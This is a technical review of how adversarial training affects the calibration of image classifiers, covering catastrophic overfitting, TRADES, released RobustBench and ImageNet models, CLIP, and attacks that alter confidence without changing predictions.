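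The collapse was barely detectable from the training loss. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network. Along this line the loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Images with a small clean margin tended to fail first. Resetting the weights to the running average whenever robust accuracy dropped, together with a modified loss, prevented the collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs. The resulting networks reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as multi-step PGD training with averaged weights.

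Single-step training can match multi-step training in robust accuracy. Whether the resulting networks are equally well calibrated is an open question, because no one seems to have published ECE figures for networks that differ only in the number of training steps.

### Calibration across the collapse

None of these studies reports ECE before and after catastrophic overfitting, but the accuracies imply a large increase under PGD. If mean confidence on PGD inputs stays at 0.6, Pan's accuracies give a gap between confidence and accuracy that grows from 0.15 to 0.595 in a single epoch. Once accuracy is near zero, the gap is nearly equal to the mean confidence.

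Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with FGSM and stopped when its accuracy under PGD began to fall, but by then that accuracy was already down to 11.8%. The network's mean confidence on the attacked images it misclassified was 0.843. Its ECE under attack was therefore at least 0.63, even if it had the lowest possible confidence, 0.1, in all its correct predictions. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.8%, and using that figure would raise the bound.

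Pan's networks may have been less overconfident because they were trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which gave the true class a probability of only 0.64 in the training labels.

If calibration is measured with the wrong attack, the same collapse could look like an improvement. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, a fully collapsed network classified 90.4% of FGSM inputs correctly but only 0.2% of PGD inputs. If its confidence was around 0.9 on both, ECE would be close to zero under FGSM and about 0.9 under PGD. A short iterative attack can also hide the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse.

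Accounts differ on what the network learns at this point. Pan argues that the FGSM perturbation becomes harmless, so the network effectively trains on clean images. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that the perturbation reveals the label. To test this, the study computed FGSM perturbations from random labels instead of the true ones. Collapsed networks predicted these random labels more often than the 10% expected by chance, and more than 90% of the time in the most extreme case, at a large training radius. Such a network may classify its training inputs correctly and with confidence that has little to do with the image.

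### PGD training and TRADES

The TRADES penalty on CIFAR-10 usually has a weight β of 6, and *SORA* (2026) still uses this value for all its TRADES runs. A larger β should lower confidence, because flatter predictions change less under attack.

The two-class Gaussian example shows roughly how large the effect is. Minimising each loss numerically with μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5 gives the classifiers below. The last two columns are confidence minus accuracy.

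| Training | Classifier weight | Clean inputs | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 | +0.10 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 1.55 | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| Min-max objective | 1 | −0.11 | 0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.73 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

TRADES with β = 1 is a compromise between ordinary and adversarial training, while β = 6 produces a classifier that is underconfident even under attack. The example leaves out memorisation, which would push confidence back up.

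There seems to be no published comparison of ECE between PGD training and TRADES at several values of β. The closest figures are again in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, which reports mean confidence on correctly classified clean images for one network per method. This was 0.566 for PGD training and 0.539 for TRADES, with clean accuracies of 83.1% and 81.5%. Both networks must have had a clean ECE of at least 0.19, because their mean confidence over all clean images would be that far below their accuracy even if they were completely certain of every wrong prediction.

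That is severe underconfidence, but it may not be typical of either method. The same table includes another PGD-trained network, trained with the Robustness library, whose confidence on correct clean images was 0.952. The two versions of PGD training differed far more than PGD training and TRADES did. This difference probably comes from the training schedule or the choice of checkpoint, and a fair comparison would have to hold both fixed.

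*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* uses the same architecture and training budget for both methods, but it measures how well uncertainty ranks errors. Its main metric, AUGRC, is the share of all images that the network accepts but misclassifies, averaged over thresholds for rejecting the least certain predictions. Lower is better. The table gives the mean of the clean and AutoAttack values, in per cent, for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

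| Data augmentation | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7.56 | 8.32 |
| Cutout | 7.64 | 7.89 |
| AutoAugment | 8.25 | 7.88 |
| AugMix | 7.93 | 9.85 |

PGD training did better than TRADES with three of the four kinds of augmentation. With basic augmentation it did so despite lower accuracy under AutoAttack (51.6% compared with 52.9%), so its uncertainty must have ranked errors better. The large difference with AugMix is less reliable, because the robust accuracy of the TRADES networks varied by almost eight points between seeds. A network can rank its errors well however overconfident or underconfident it is, so these results don't show which method is better calibrated.

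Measuring ECE at several values of β also requires more than one attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) counted training runs in which accuracy under ten-step PGD was well above accuracy under Square attack, which suggests that the gradients had become misleading. On CIFAR-100, this happened in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10, it happened in one of six runs at β = 1 and none at the higher values. PGD overstates robust accuracy in the affected networks, so an overconfident network would appear better calibrated at low β than it is.

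## Released CIFAR-10 models: underconfident or better calibrated?

Training many networks to compare their calibration takes a lot of compute, so two studies measured networks that others had already released. Croce and colleagues found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were much worse calibrated on clean images than an ordinary network, while Grabinski and colleagues found that the robust networks were much better calibrated. The studies used largely the same robust networks and obtained similar values for them, so their disagreement comes from the ordinary networks.

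### Underconfidence on clean images

Croce and colleagues analysed networks from the RobustBench Model Zoo, a collection of downloadable checkpoints that at the time held 39 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the ℓ∞ leaderboard. They computed ECE on clean images with 15 equal-width bins, then searched a grid of temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 for the one with the lowest ECE.

The ℓ∞ networks had a mean ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. Most were underconfident, since their best temperature was below 1. Their clean accuracy averaged about 87%. A network with these averages would have a mean confidence of about 0.66 if it were underconfident at every confidence level.

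One network, which uses hypersphere embedding, had an ECE of 0.70. If the average covers all 39 networks, leaving this one out lowers it only to about 0.20, so a single outlier does not explain the underconfidence.

Temperature scaling closed much, but not all, of the ECE gap between robust and ordinary networks. The ordinary network's ECE fell from 0.037 to 0.011, while the scaled values for the ℓ∞ networks appear only in a plot. Croce and colleagues conclude that robust training itself should include some form of calibration. They don't mention fitting the temperature on separate images, so the scaled values may be too low, but the effect should be small with one fitted number and 10,000 test images.

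Most networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were also underconfident, and were worse calibrated than the ordinary network both before and after scaling. There were two exceptions. A network by Engstrom and colleagues had an ECE of 0.014 before scaling, compared with 0.037 for the ordinary network. A network by Gowal and colleagues had an ECE of 0.010 after scaling, compared with 0.011, a difference well within sampling noise. The claim that ℓ2 training can improve calibration before scaling therefore depends on one network.

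Very few robust networks were overconfident. In the ℓ∞ comparison, only one was, a network that Ding and colleagues trained to maximise the margin, with a perturbation radius that adapts to each image. In the ℓ2 comparison, a second network by Ding and colleagues and one by Rony and colleagues were overconfident, and neither method uses a fixed radius. A likely reason is that a fixed-radius attack pushes images near a class boundary well over to the wrong side, where large logits lead to a high loss. If the attack is weaker on those images, the network can become more confident with little increase in loss.

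### Robust networks and their ordinary counterparts

Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 robust networks from the same leaderboards: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. For comparison, they also trained each CIFAR architecture without attacks or extra data. Their 49 CIFAR-10 networks include all 39 from the Model Zoo, judging by authors, architecture and clean accuracy. They measured confidence on clean images and on images perturbed by the PGD and Square attacks. The table gives the mean ECE and its standard deviation across networks.

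| Dataset | Networks | Clean | PGD | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.66 ± 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.19 ± 0.15 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 0.21 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.31 ± 0.13 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 0.30 ± 0.17 | 0.23 ± 0.15 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |

On CIFAR-10, the robust networks had a far lower ECE in all three conditions. On CIFAR-100, the robust and ordinary networks had almost the same average ECE on clean images, and the robust networks had a slightly higher ECE under PGD. But the caption to the CIFAR-100 results describes the robust networks' ECE as significantly lower on all samples. Grabinski and colleagues do warn that ECE is unreliable on CIFAR-100 because accuracy is low, especially under PGD, where the ordinary networks are almost always wrong.

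Grabinski and colleagues also became more cautious in their conclusions. In an earlier workshop version, they wrote that adversarial training makes models better calibrated. In the conference version, they conclude only that it makes models less overconfident, and they say that robust models are not always better calibrated than ordinary ones, especially on clean data. This caveat is consistent with the CIFAR-100 results and those of Croce and colleagues, but not with the gap between 0.19 and 0.67 on clean CIFAR-10 images.

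### The ordinary networks' ECE does not fit their accuracy

The two studies roughly agree on the calibration of robust networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, with a mean ECE of 0.21 in one and 0.19 in the other. The ten networks that appear only in the larger sample would fully account for the difference if their mean ECE were about 0.11, which is plausible.

For ordinary networks, the values are 0.04 and 0.67. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 1. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Grabinski and colleagues trained had a mean clean accuracy of about 92%, so their mean ECE could be at most about 0.08 if they were all overconfident in this way.

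In general, ECE ≤ 2 − a − c, where a is accuracy and c is mean confidence. A network with 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.67 therefore has a mean confidence of at most 0.38. At the average accuracy of 92%, the limit is 0.40. Yet the paper describes ordinary networks as highly confident in all their predictions, correct or incorrect.

The value under Square attack has the same problem. According to the colour scales in the paper's plots, the ordinary networks were roughly 65% to 80% accurate under this attack. Overconfidence alone could then give an ECE of at most 0.35, but the reported mean is 0.66. Only the PGD value is easy to believe, because accuracy under PGD was below about 20% and an overconfident network could well have an ECE of 0.68.

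A different definition of ECE might explain the discrepancy, but the agreement on robust networks counts against it. Grabinski and colleagues define ECE with an exponent p on each gap and don't state which value they used. With a large p, a few badly calibrated bins could produce a high ECE even if most predictions are well calibrated. But a larger p can only raise ECE, for robust and ordinary networks alike, and the robust values already match those of Croce and colleagues.

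Another possibility is that Grabinski and colleagues mixed up ECE with "overconfidence", their term for the mean confidence on wrong predictions. An overconfidence of 0.67 would be unremarkable for an ordinary network. In the workshop version, they plotted overconfidence and ECE for CIFAR-10 on identical vertical scales and cited the ECE plot as evidence of lower overconfidence. However, the same mix-up would mean that the robust networks had a mean confidence of only 0.19 on their errors, which is close to 0.1, the lowest confidence possible with ten classes.

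The ordinary networks may also have been unusual. Grabinski and colleagues trained them for 125 epochs with a weight decay of 0.01, while 0.0005 is more common. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each update, which tends to keep logits small. In ten of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs, the ordinary network was less accurate on clean images than its robust partner, which suggests that some of the ordinary networks were poorly trained. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary networks' mean ECE of 0.31 exceeds their mean error rate of 0.27, so at least some of them must have been underconfident at some confidence levels. But underconfidence could explain the CIFAR-10 value only if the ordinary networks had low confidence on most clean images, which the paper's plots contradict.

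None of these explanations accounts for all the values, but recomputing ECE and mean confidence on the networks that Grabinski and colleagues released should resolve the discrepancy. Until then, 0.04 is the more credible value for ordinary networks because it is close to the 0.046 that Guo and colleagues measured for a CIFAR-10 ResNet and the 0.029 that Kireev and colleagues measured. So on clean CIFAR-10 images, most released robust networks are worse calibrated than ordinary ones unless someone adjusts the temperature.

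### Low confidence in errors and underconfidence overall

The finding that robust networks are less confident in their errors doesn't depend on the ECE values. Grabinski and colleagues plotted each network's mean confidence on correct predictions against its mean confidence on wrong ones. Robust networks were less confident than ordinary ones in both, on clean and on attacked images. Under PGD attack, ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when correct.

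This is compatible with underconfidence. Suppose an ordinary and a robust network each classify 100 clean images, at two levels of confidence.

| Network | Predictions | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 0.99 | 88 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.85 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Robust | 70 | 0.75 | 67 | 0.96 |
| Robust | 30 | 0.45 | 20 | 0.67 |

The ordinary network makes five errors, with a mean confidence of 0.91 on them, and the robust one makes 13, with a mean confidence of 0.52. The robust network is far less overconfident in the sense that Grabinski and colleagues use, but it is also underconfident at both levels. Its accuracy is 0.87 and its overall mean confidence is 0.66, so its ECE is 0.21, the same as the RobustBench average. The ordinary network has an accuracy of 0.95, an overall mean confidence of 0.98 and an ECE of only 0.03.

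Which network is better depends on the use. If a system acts on any prediction with a confidence above 0.8, it acts on all five of the ordinary network's errors but never on the robust network's predictions. If the system uses the probabilities to estimate how many predictions are correct, its estimate is 98 for the ordinary network, when 95 are correct, and 66 for the robust network, when 87 are correct.

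### Detecting errors by confidence

Grabinski and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates the two no better than chance.

On clean images, confidence separated correct from wrong predictions about equally well, on average, for robust and ordinary networks. Under PGD attacks, it still did so for the robust networks but not for the ordinary ones.

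| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Adversarial, modified pooling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, learnable activation | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

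An AUC of 0.09 means that wrong predictions usually have higher confidence than correct ones, so rejecting the least confident predictions would discard mostly correct ones. This happens because PGD can easily keep raising an ordinary network's loss.

The robust networks' AUC of 0.96 or more under PGD is surprisingly high. It exceeds their AUC on clean images, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* reports only 0.777 for PGD-trained networks under a 100-step attack. The two sets of networks differ, and the attack settings probably do too, so it is still uncertain how well confidence predicts errors under a strong attack.

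Good separation is compatible with a high ECE, so the robust networks' mean ECE of 0.27 under PGD may come partly from underconfidence in correct predictions. Grabinski and colleagues don't report the signed gap, which would show whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident overall.

Grabinski and colleagues also tested whether confidence can be used to detect attacks, by comparing correct predictions on clean images with wrong predictions on attacked ones. Under PGD, this worked for robust networks but not for ordinary ones. Under Square attack, it worked almost equally well for both. They conclude that robust networks overfit to the gradient-based attacks used in training. A simpler explanation is that Square attack's stopping rule leaves images near a class boundary, where even an ordinary network has low confidence.

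Another result they cite as evidence of overfitting is that ordinary networks were sometimes more accurate than robust ones under Square attack. This is hard to reconcile with their ImageNet results, where the same attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 11.5% while every robust network stayed above 40%. The CIFAR networks may have faced a weaker version of the attack, or one with different settings. Until that is clear, the result is weak evidence of overfitting.

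On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, robust networks were also less confident in their errors. Their confidence separated correct from wrong predictions better on average, but worse for corruptions that change an image's colours or contrast, such as fog. Kireev and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with added fog or reduced contrast.

### Architecture and the scale of the logits

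Some differences in confidence between released networks come from architecture rather than adversarial training. Four CIFAR-10 networks, two robust ones and their ordinary counterparts, were much less confident than the others on clean images, in both correct and wrong predictions. One pair used hypersphere embedding, and the other used an ensemble of three pretrained ResNet-50 networks. Since the ordinary counterparts also had low confidence, attacks during training cannot be the main cause.

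Hypersphere embedding rescales the feature vector of each image and the weight vector of each class to length 1. Each logit is then the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1 unless the network multiplies it by a constant. Suppose the ten class vectors point in evenly spread directions, and an image's feature vector points exactly along one of them. The logit is 1 for that class and −1/9 for each other class, which gives a confidence of

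$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+9e^{-1/9}} = 0.25$$

If cosines are used as logits without a multiplier, even a perfect match has a confidence of only 0.25. The robust network with hypersphere embedding in RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 85.1% and an ECE of 0.70. If it is underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence is 0.15, which would be consistent with cosines used without a multiplier. A temperature of 0.1 would raise the confidence of a perfect match from 0.25 to above 0.999. So this network's ECE, the highest in the RobustBench comparison, may be due mostly to the scale of its logits, which is easy to correct.

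Grabinski and colleagues believe two changes improve calibration. FrequencyLowCut pooling changes how a network reduces the resolution of its feature maps, to avoid aliasing (the false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too coarsely). The other change, from Dai and colleagues, replaces the usual ReLU with a learnable activation function. In both cases, confidence was high on correct predictions and lower on wrong ones, and the two sets of confidence values overlapped less than in another robust network with the same basic architecture.

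The evidence for both is weak. AUC improves by at most 0.04 over the other robust networks, and the effect on corrupted images was marginal. The networks in each comparison came from different research groups, and the one with modified pooling was trained against single-step FGSM, so training methods could explain the differences. Less overlap isn't the same as better calibration, and Grabinski and colleagues don't report ECE separately for these comparisons.

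They also write that only one RobustBench model uses an activation function other than ReLU. But Croce and colleagues note that WideResNet-28-10 networks by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues use Swish, a smooth alternative, and both are in the sample. A comparison of smooth activations with ReLU could therefore use more networks than the one by Dai and colleagues. The cleanest test would change only the activation function and keep the data, attack and schedule fixed.

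### How researchers chose the released checkpoints

The released networks are not a random sample of adversarially trained networks. RobustBench ranks networks by robust accuracy, so researchers have a reason to submit the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues observed that most proposed improvements to adversarial training were less effective than early stopping on recent benchmarks. A network from the end of a long run would therefore tend to rank poorly.

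Croce and colleagues list early stopping, extra data and weight averaging among the enhancements that the best entries use. As examples of early stopping, they cite papers by Rice and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (who introduced TRADES), and Gowal and colleagues. These three papers account for six of the 39 ℓ∞ networks. The leaderboard tables give each network's accuracy, architecture and use of extra data, but not how its checkpoint was chosen, so the exact number of early-stopped networks is unclear.

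This selection could explain an apparent conflict with *Soften to Defend*, where an adversarially trained network had a lower clean ECE than an ordinary one. That network's confidence kept rising after the best checkpoint, while its clean accuracy hardly changed. If it was underconfident on clean images at the best checkpoint, the extra confidence would have improved its calibration on them, even as calibration under attack got much worse. Early stopping would then leave released networks more underconfident on clean images than they would be at the final epoch. Measuring the signed gap on clean images at both checkpoints of several runs would test this.

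Extra data also complicate the comparison. Thirteen of the 39 networks trained on additional data, which makes memorisation harder and may keep confidence lower. None of the ordinary counterparts that Grabinski and colleagues trained used extra data. The networks are also not independent, since 13 of the 39 come from just three papers, so an average over the collection gives a lot of weight to a few training recipes.

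## Released ImageNet models: a larger sample gives a different answer

On ImageNet, too, the measured effect of adversarial training on calibration depends heavily on which ordinary networks are used for comparison. Grabinski and colleagues found that five robust ImageNet networks had a lower ECE than one ordinary ResNet-50. A later study of 326 models found that the robust ones had a slightly higher ECE.

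The five robust networks were three ResNet-50s, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50-2. Their clean accuracies ranged from 52.5% to 68.4%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Grabinski and colleagues downloaded the ordinary network because those they trained themselves, as they had for CIFAR-10, performed poorly. They plotted the ECE values as bars without giving numbers, and they warn that the sample is too small for general conclusions.

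They also suggest that larger robust networks are better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, since the WideResNet did best under attack and the ResNet-18 worst. But they measured this with precision–recall curves, which depend on the share of predictions that are correct. A more accurate network tends to have a better curve even if its confidence is no more informative, and the WideResNet was also the most accurate robust network.

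Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues first posted the larger study, *Beyond Accuracy*, in March 2025. The 2026 study of satellite images is another paper with the same main title. They measured nine properties of each model: accuracy, calibration, class balance, number of parameters, reliance on the object rather than the background, reliance on shape rather than texture, and robustness to attacks, to corruptions and to other kinds of images, such as sketches. They measured calibration only on clean images.

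### A combined calibration error

Their calibration measure is the geometric mean of ECE and adaptive calibration error (ACE), each with 15 bins:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{ECE}\cdot\mathrm{ACE}}$$

The combined errors are small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, because ACE averages over all 1,000 classes. The gap in any bin is at most the sum of its accuracy and confidence, which each average exactly 1/1000 over all classes and bins, so ACE cannot exceed 0.002. For an ordinary ResNet-152, Hesse and colleagues report an ECE of 0.05 and a combined error of 0.0023, which implies an ACE of about 0.0001.

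The combined error also penalizes underconfidence more than overconfidence. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, but each ACE bin holds a fifteenth of all images, or about 3,333. The images that a network confidently assigns to a class therefore all fall in that class's top bin, along with thousands of others.

Suppose two networks both have an accuracy of 0.8 and predict every class equally often. The overconfident network has a confidence of 1 on every image, while the underconfident one has a confidence of 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other classes. Both have an ECE of 0.2. Suppose also that the top bin for each class contains all 50 images of that class. The overconfident network's probabilities in that bin add up to 50, which matches the number of images of that class, so its ACE is zero. The underconfident network assigns much of its probability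 for the class to images in lower bins, so its ACE is 0.00075.

| Network | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | ACE | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Underconfident | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.00075 | 0.012 |

Real networks are less extreme, partly because an underconfident network assigns much of the remaining probability to similar classes, whose top bins may also contain the image. The asymmetry could still count against robust networks, since most released robust CIFAR-10 networks are underconfident. Reporting the two errors separately would avoid this problem, and *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) defines a measure for each.

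### Eleven pairs of networks

Hesse and colleagues compared 11 adversarially trained networks with 11 standard counterparts. The mean combined error was 0.0068 for the robust networks and 0.0056 for the standard ones, with a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2. They call this a trend in the main text but write in the appendix that adversarial training "impairs calibration", which is too strong for a difference that could easily be due to chance.

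The effective sample is also smaller than 11. The robust networks come from only three research groups, and two of the standard networks, ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L (from a recent family of convolutional networks), appear twice because each has two robust counterparts. Grouping the published values by architecture shows where the difference comes from.

| Architecture | Pairs | Standard | Adversarially trained |
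|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 | 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0032 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 0.0078 | 0.0074 |
| Transformers | 3 | 0.0036 | 0.0079 |
| All | 11 | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

The three transformer pairs account for the whole difference, because the small changes in the other two groups cancel. The robust ConvNeXts and robust transformers all have combined errors between 0.0069 and 0.0083, but the standard ConvNeXts were already at that level without any attack. The transformers changed more because they started from a different level, so this doesn't mean that adversarial training is especially bad for them.

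Differences in standard training explain much of the variation among ConvNeXts. Standard ConvNeXts that were also trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of the dataset, had far lower combined errors than those that were not (0.0019 versus 0.0089 for ConvNeXt-B, and 0.0016 versus 0.0064 for ConvNeXt-L). Across 14 convolutional networks, training on the larger dataset lowered the mean combined error from 0.0048 to 0.0026, a bigger and statistically clearer change than adversarial training produced.

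Hesse and colleagues also found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error across all 326 models (rank correlation 0.07, p = 0.23). This is weak evidence about adversarial training, because only 12 of the models were adversarially trained. Their robustness measure, based on FGSM and PGD, also gives high values to some ordinary networks. One group of these, trained with a modern 600-epoch recipe, scored 0.47, close to the adversarially trained group's 0.52. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary group scored 0.05 and the adversarially trained group scored 0.68. All the significant correlations remained significant when AutoAttack replaced the original measure, but the sample still contained few robust networks.

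### Which standard networks?

To find out why their result differed from the earlier one, Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison with a similar set of networks, consisting of standard and robust versions of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-50-2. This time they used plain ECE, which averaged 0.272 for the standard networks and 0.088 for the robust ones, so they reproduced the earlier finding. They conclude that the discrepancy comes from the limited choice of models in earlier work.

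But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three pairs, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2, are also among the 11, and there the robust versions have the higher combined error. The change of measure could contribute, but the standard networks' ECE of 0.272 is puzzling, because Hesse and colleagues report a mean ECE of only 0.040 for five standard ResNets, including a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, in a different comparison in the same appendix.

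If both comparisons used the same weights, the ECEs of these two networks would sum to at most 0.198, the total for all five ResNets. The three networks in the repeated comparison have a total of 0.817, so the WideResNet-50-2 would need an ECE of at least 0.619. Its accuracy is 78%, so overconfidence alone could give it an ECE of at most 0.22. The repeated comparison most likely used different weights for some of the standard networks, although a mistake is also possible.

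The standard networks in the repeated comparison were probably underconfident. Their mean ECE was 0.272, but with the accuracies in the model list, complete confidence in every prediction would give the three networks a mean ECE of only 0.253. More accurate weights would lower that figure further. Adversarial training may therefore have looked good only because the standard networks had unusually low confidence. The same robust networks would have looked worse against the five ResNets, which had a mean ECE of 0.040.

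This makes the original ImageNet result harder to interpret. Grabinski and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had the same accuracy, 76%, as the standard ResNet-50 in the larger study. If it had the same weights, its clean ECE was probably near 0.04. But Grabinski and colleagues reported that all five of their robust networks had a lower ECE than the ordinary one, and those five appear to include the three with a mean ECE of 0.088. Their ECE for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks was also implausibly high, so the same problem may affect their results on both datasets.

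The simplest check would be to compute plain ECE and the signed gap for the 11 pairs, using the code and models that Hesse and colleagues released. Until someone does this, the ImageNet evidence doesn't show that adversarial training generally improves or worsens calibration. The comparison of 11 pairs covers more architectures, but its measure obscures the direction of the error. Although the three-pair comparison uses the right measure, its result depends on which standard weights are used.

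### Training length across finished models

Hesse and colleagues also compared standard training recipes of different lengths. The A1, A2 and A3 recipes from Wightman and colleagues (2021) last 600, 300 and 100 epochs. For 19 convolutional architectures, the mean combined errors on clean images were as follows.

| Training | Epochs | Mean combined error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier standard recipes | Varied | 0.0044 |
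| A3 | 100 | 0.0048 |
| A2 | 300 | 0.0026 |
| A1 | 600 | 0.0030 |

They conclude that longer training improves calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had found the opposite for BiT models, a family of large ResNets. But the 600-epoch recipe (A1) was no better than the 300-epoch one (A2), and three standard networks (SENet-154, ResNet-50-D and EfficientNet-B4) account for most of the difference from the earlier recipes. Without these three architectures, the means are 0.0031 for the earlier recipes, 0.0026 for A2 and 0.0030 for A1. For 10 of the 19 architectures, the A1 network had a higher combined error than its standard counterpart.

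The BiT checkpoints were not publicly available, so Hesse and colleagues tried to reproduce the earlier finding with five similar ResNets. The table below shows their ECE figures. The combined errors are averages of their values for individual models.

| Training of the five ResNets | Mean ECE | Mean combined error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier standard recipes | 0.040 | 0.0021 |
| A2, 300 epochs | 0.103 | 0.0026 |
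| A1, 600 epochs | 0.085 | 0.0039 |

Both long recipes gave a higher ECE than the earlier ones, which Hesse and colleagues count as a successful reproduction. However, the 600-epoch networks had a lower ECE than the 300-epoch ones, so ECE doesn't consistently increase with training length. The combined error ranks the two long recipes, A1 and A2, in the opposite order from ECE, so it can't replace ECE even when comparing networks with the same architectures.

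The recipes also differ in more than training length. They use objectives that treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, as well as newer data augmentation and optimisers, any of which can change confidence. For the ResNets, changing the recipe seems to affect ECE more than the difference between 300 and 600 epochs does.

Even if the recipes differed only in length, comparing finished networks would not show how calibration changes during a run. Each recipe lowers the learning rate over its own schedule, so a finished 100-epoch network is very different from a network 100 epochs into a 600-epoch run. With a cosine schedule that ends at zero, for example, the learning rate reaches zero at the end of the 100-epoch run but is still at 93% of its initial value at epoch 100 of the longer run. Calibration can change sharply as the learning rate falls, as it did in the 200-epoch adversarial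 run in *Soften to Defend*.

The results for A1, A2 and A3 don't conflict with the late rise in adversarial ECE in *Soften to Defend*. They compare finished networks, and a long recipe could produce a well-calibrated final network even if an earlier checkpoint was better still. Someone can use such a comparison to help choose the length of a run, and then track the run itself to help decide when to stop it. The results also come from standard training and clean images, where robust overfitting doesn't arise.

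### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions. It can classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, so it doesn't need training on those specific classes. Hesse and colleagues report a mean combined error of 0.0337 for 24 such models, compared with 0.0044 for standard counterparts. None of these models was adversarially trained.

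Much of this difference may come from the scale of the logits. Suppose a model ranks the classes well but gives each a probability of almost exactly 0.001. Its ECE then nearly equals its accuracy, and its ACE is about 0.0019. With an accuracy of 0.82, the combined error would be 0.039, which matches the reported value for the largest SigLIP 2 model. The same calculation fits the values for several other models.

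As with hypersphere embedding, the logits of these models are cosines, normally multiplied by a large constant. Without the constant, confidence cannot exceed about 0.007 with 1,000 classes. Hesse and colleagues may therefore have left the constant out for many of the models. If so, the high errors are weak evidence of how well calibrated these models are in normal use.

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that the original CLIP model often had lower uncertainty on attacked images than on clean ones, even at an attack radius of only 1/255. This held on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets. They fine-tuned the image encoder on attacked images, treating the logits as amounts of evidence for each class and penalising changes in both the relative evidence and its total. They report better-calibrated uncertainty under attack across 16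 datasets, with competitive robustness.

Their method also replaces CLIP's learned scaling constant with a smaller one. Lu and colleagues show that this has the same effect as temperature scaling with T above 1, so some of the improvement may come from the higher temperature rather than from adversarial fine-tuning. The main illustration of the method shows that uncertainty rises when images are attacked, which is desirable but doesn't establish that confidence matches accuracy.

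## Attacks on confidence, and extreme confidence that blocks attacks

PGD searches for perturbations that raise the loss, which usually means changing the predicted class. An attacker can instead keep the predicted class and change only the confidence. Accuracy then stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone won't reveal the attack. But a system that passes uncertain cases to a human may pass on far too many or too few. A low ECE under PGD therefore doesn't imply a low ECE under every perturbation of the same size.

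### Four calibration attacks

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) defined four attacks that alter a model's confidence without changing the predicted class. The underconfidence attack shrinks the difference between the two largest class probabilities, and the overconfidence attack raises the largest one. The random confidence attack moves each image's confidence towards a random target. The maximum miscalibration attack uses the true labels to lower confidence in correct predictions and raise it in wrong ones.

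With $K$ classes and accuracy $a$, the worst possible result is a confidence of $1/K$ in every correct prediction and 1 in every wrong one. The ECE is then

$$a\Big(1-\frac1K\Big) + (1-a) = 1-\frac aK$$

which is 0.91 for ten classes and an accuracy of 0.9.

Obadinma and colleagues built versions of these attacks from both Square attack and PGD. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 with 88% accuracy, the Square attack versions raised ECE from 0.052 to 0.540 for the underconfidence attack and to 0.606 for the maximum miscalibration attack. The overconfidence attack raised it only to 0.124, which is close to the network's error rate, roughly the highest ECE that overconfidence alone can produce.

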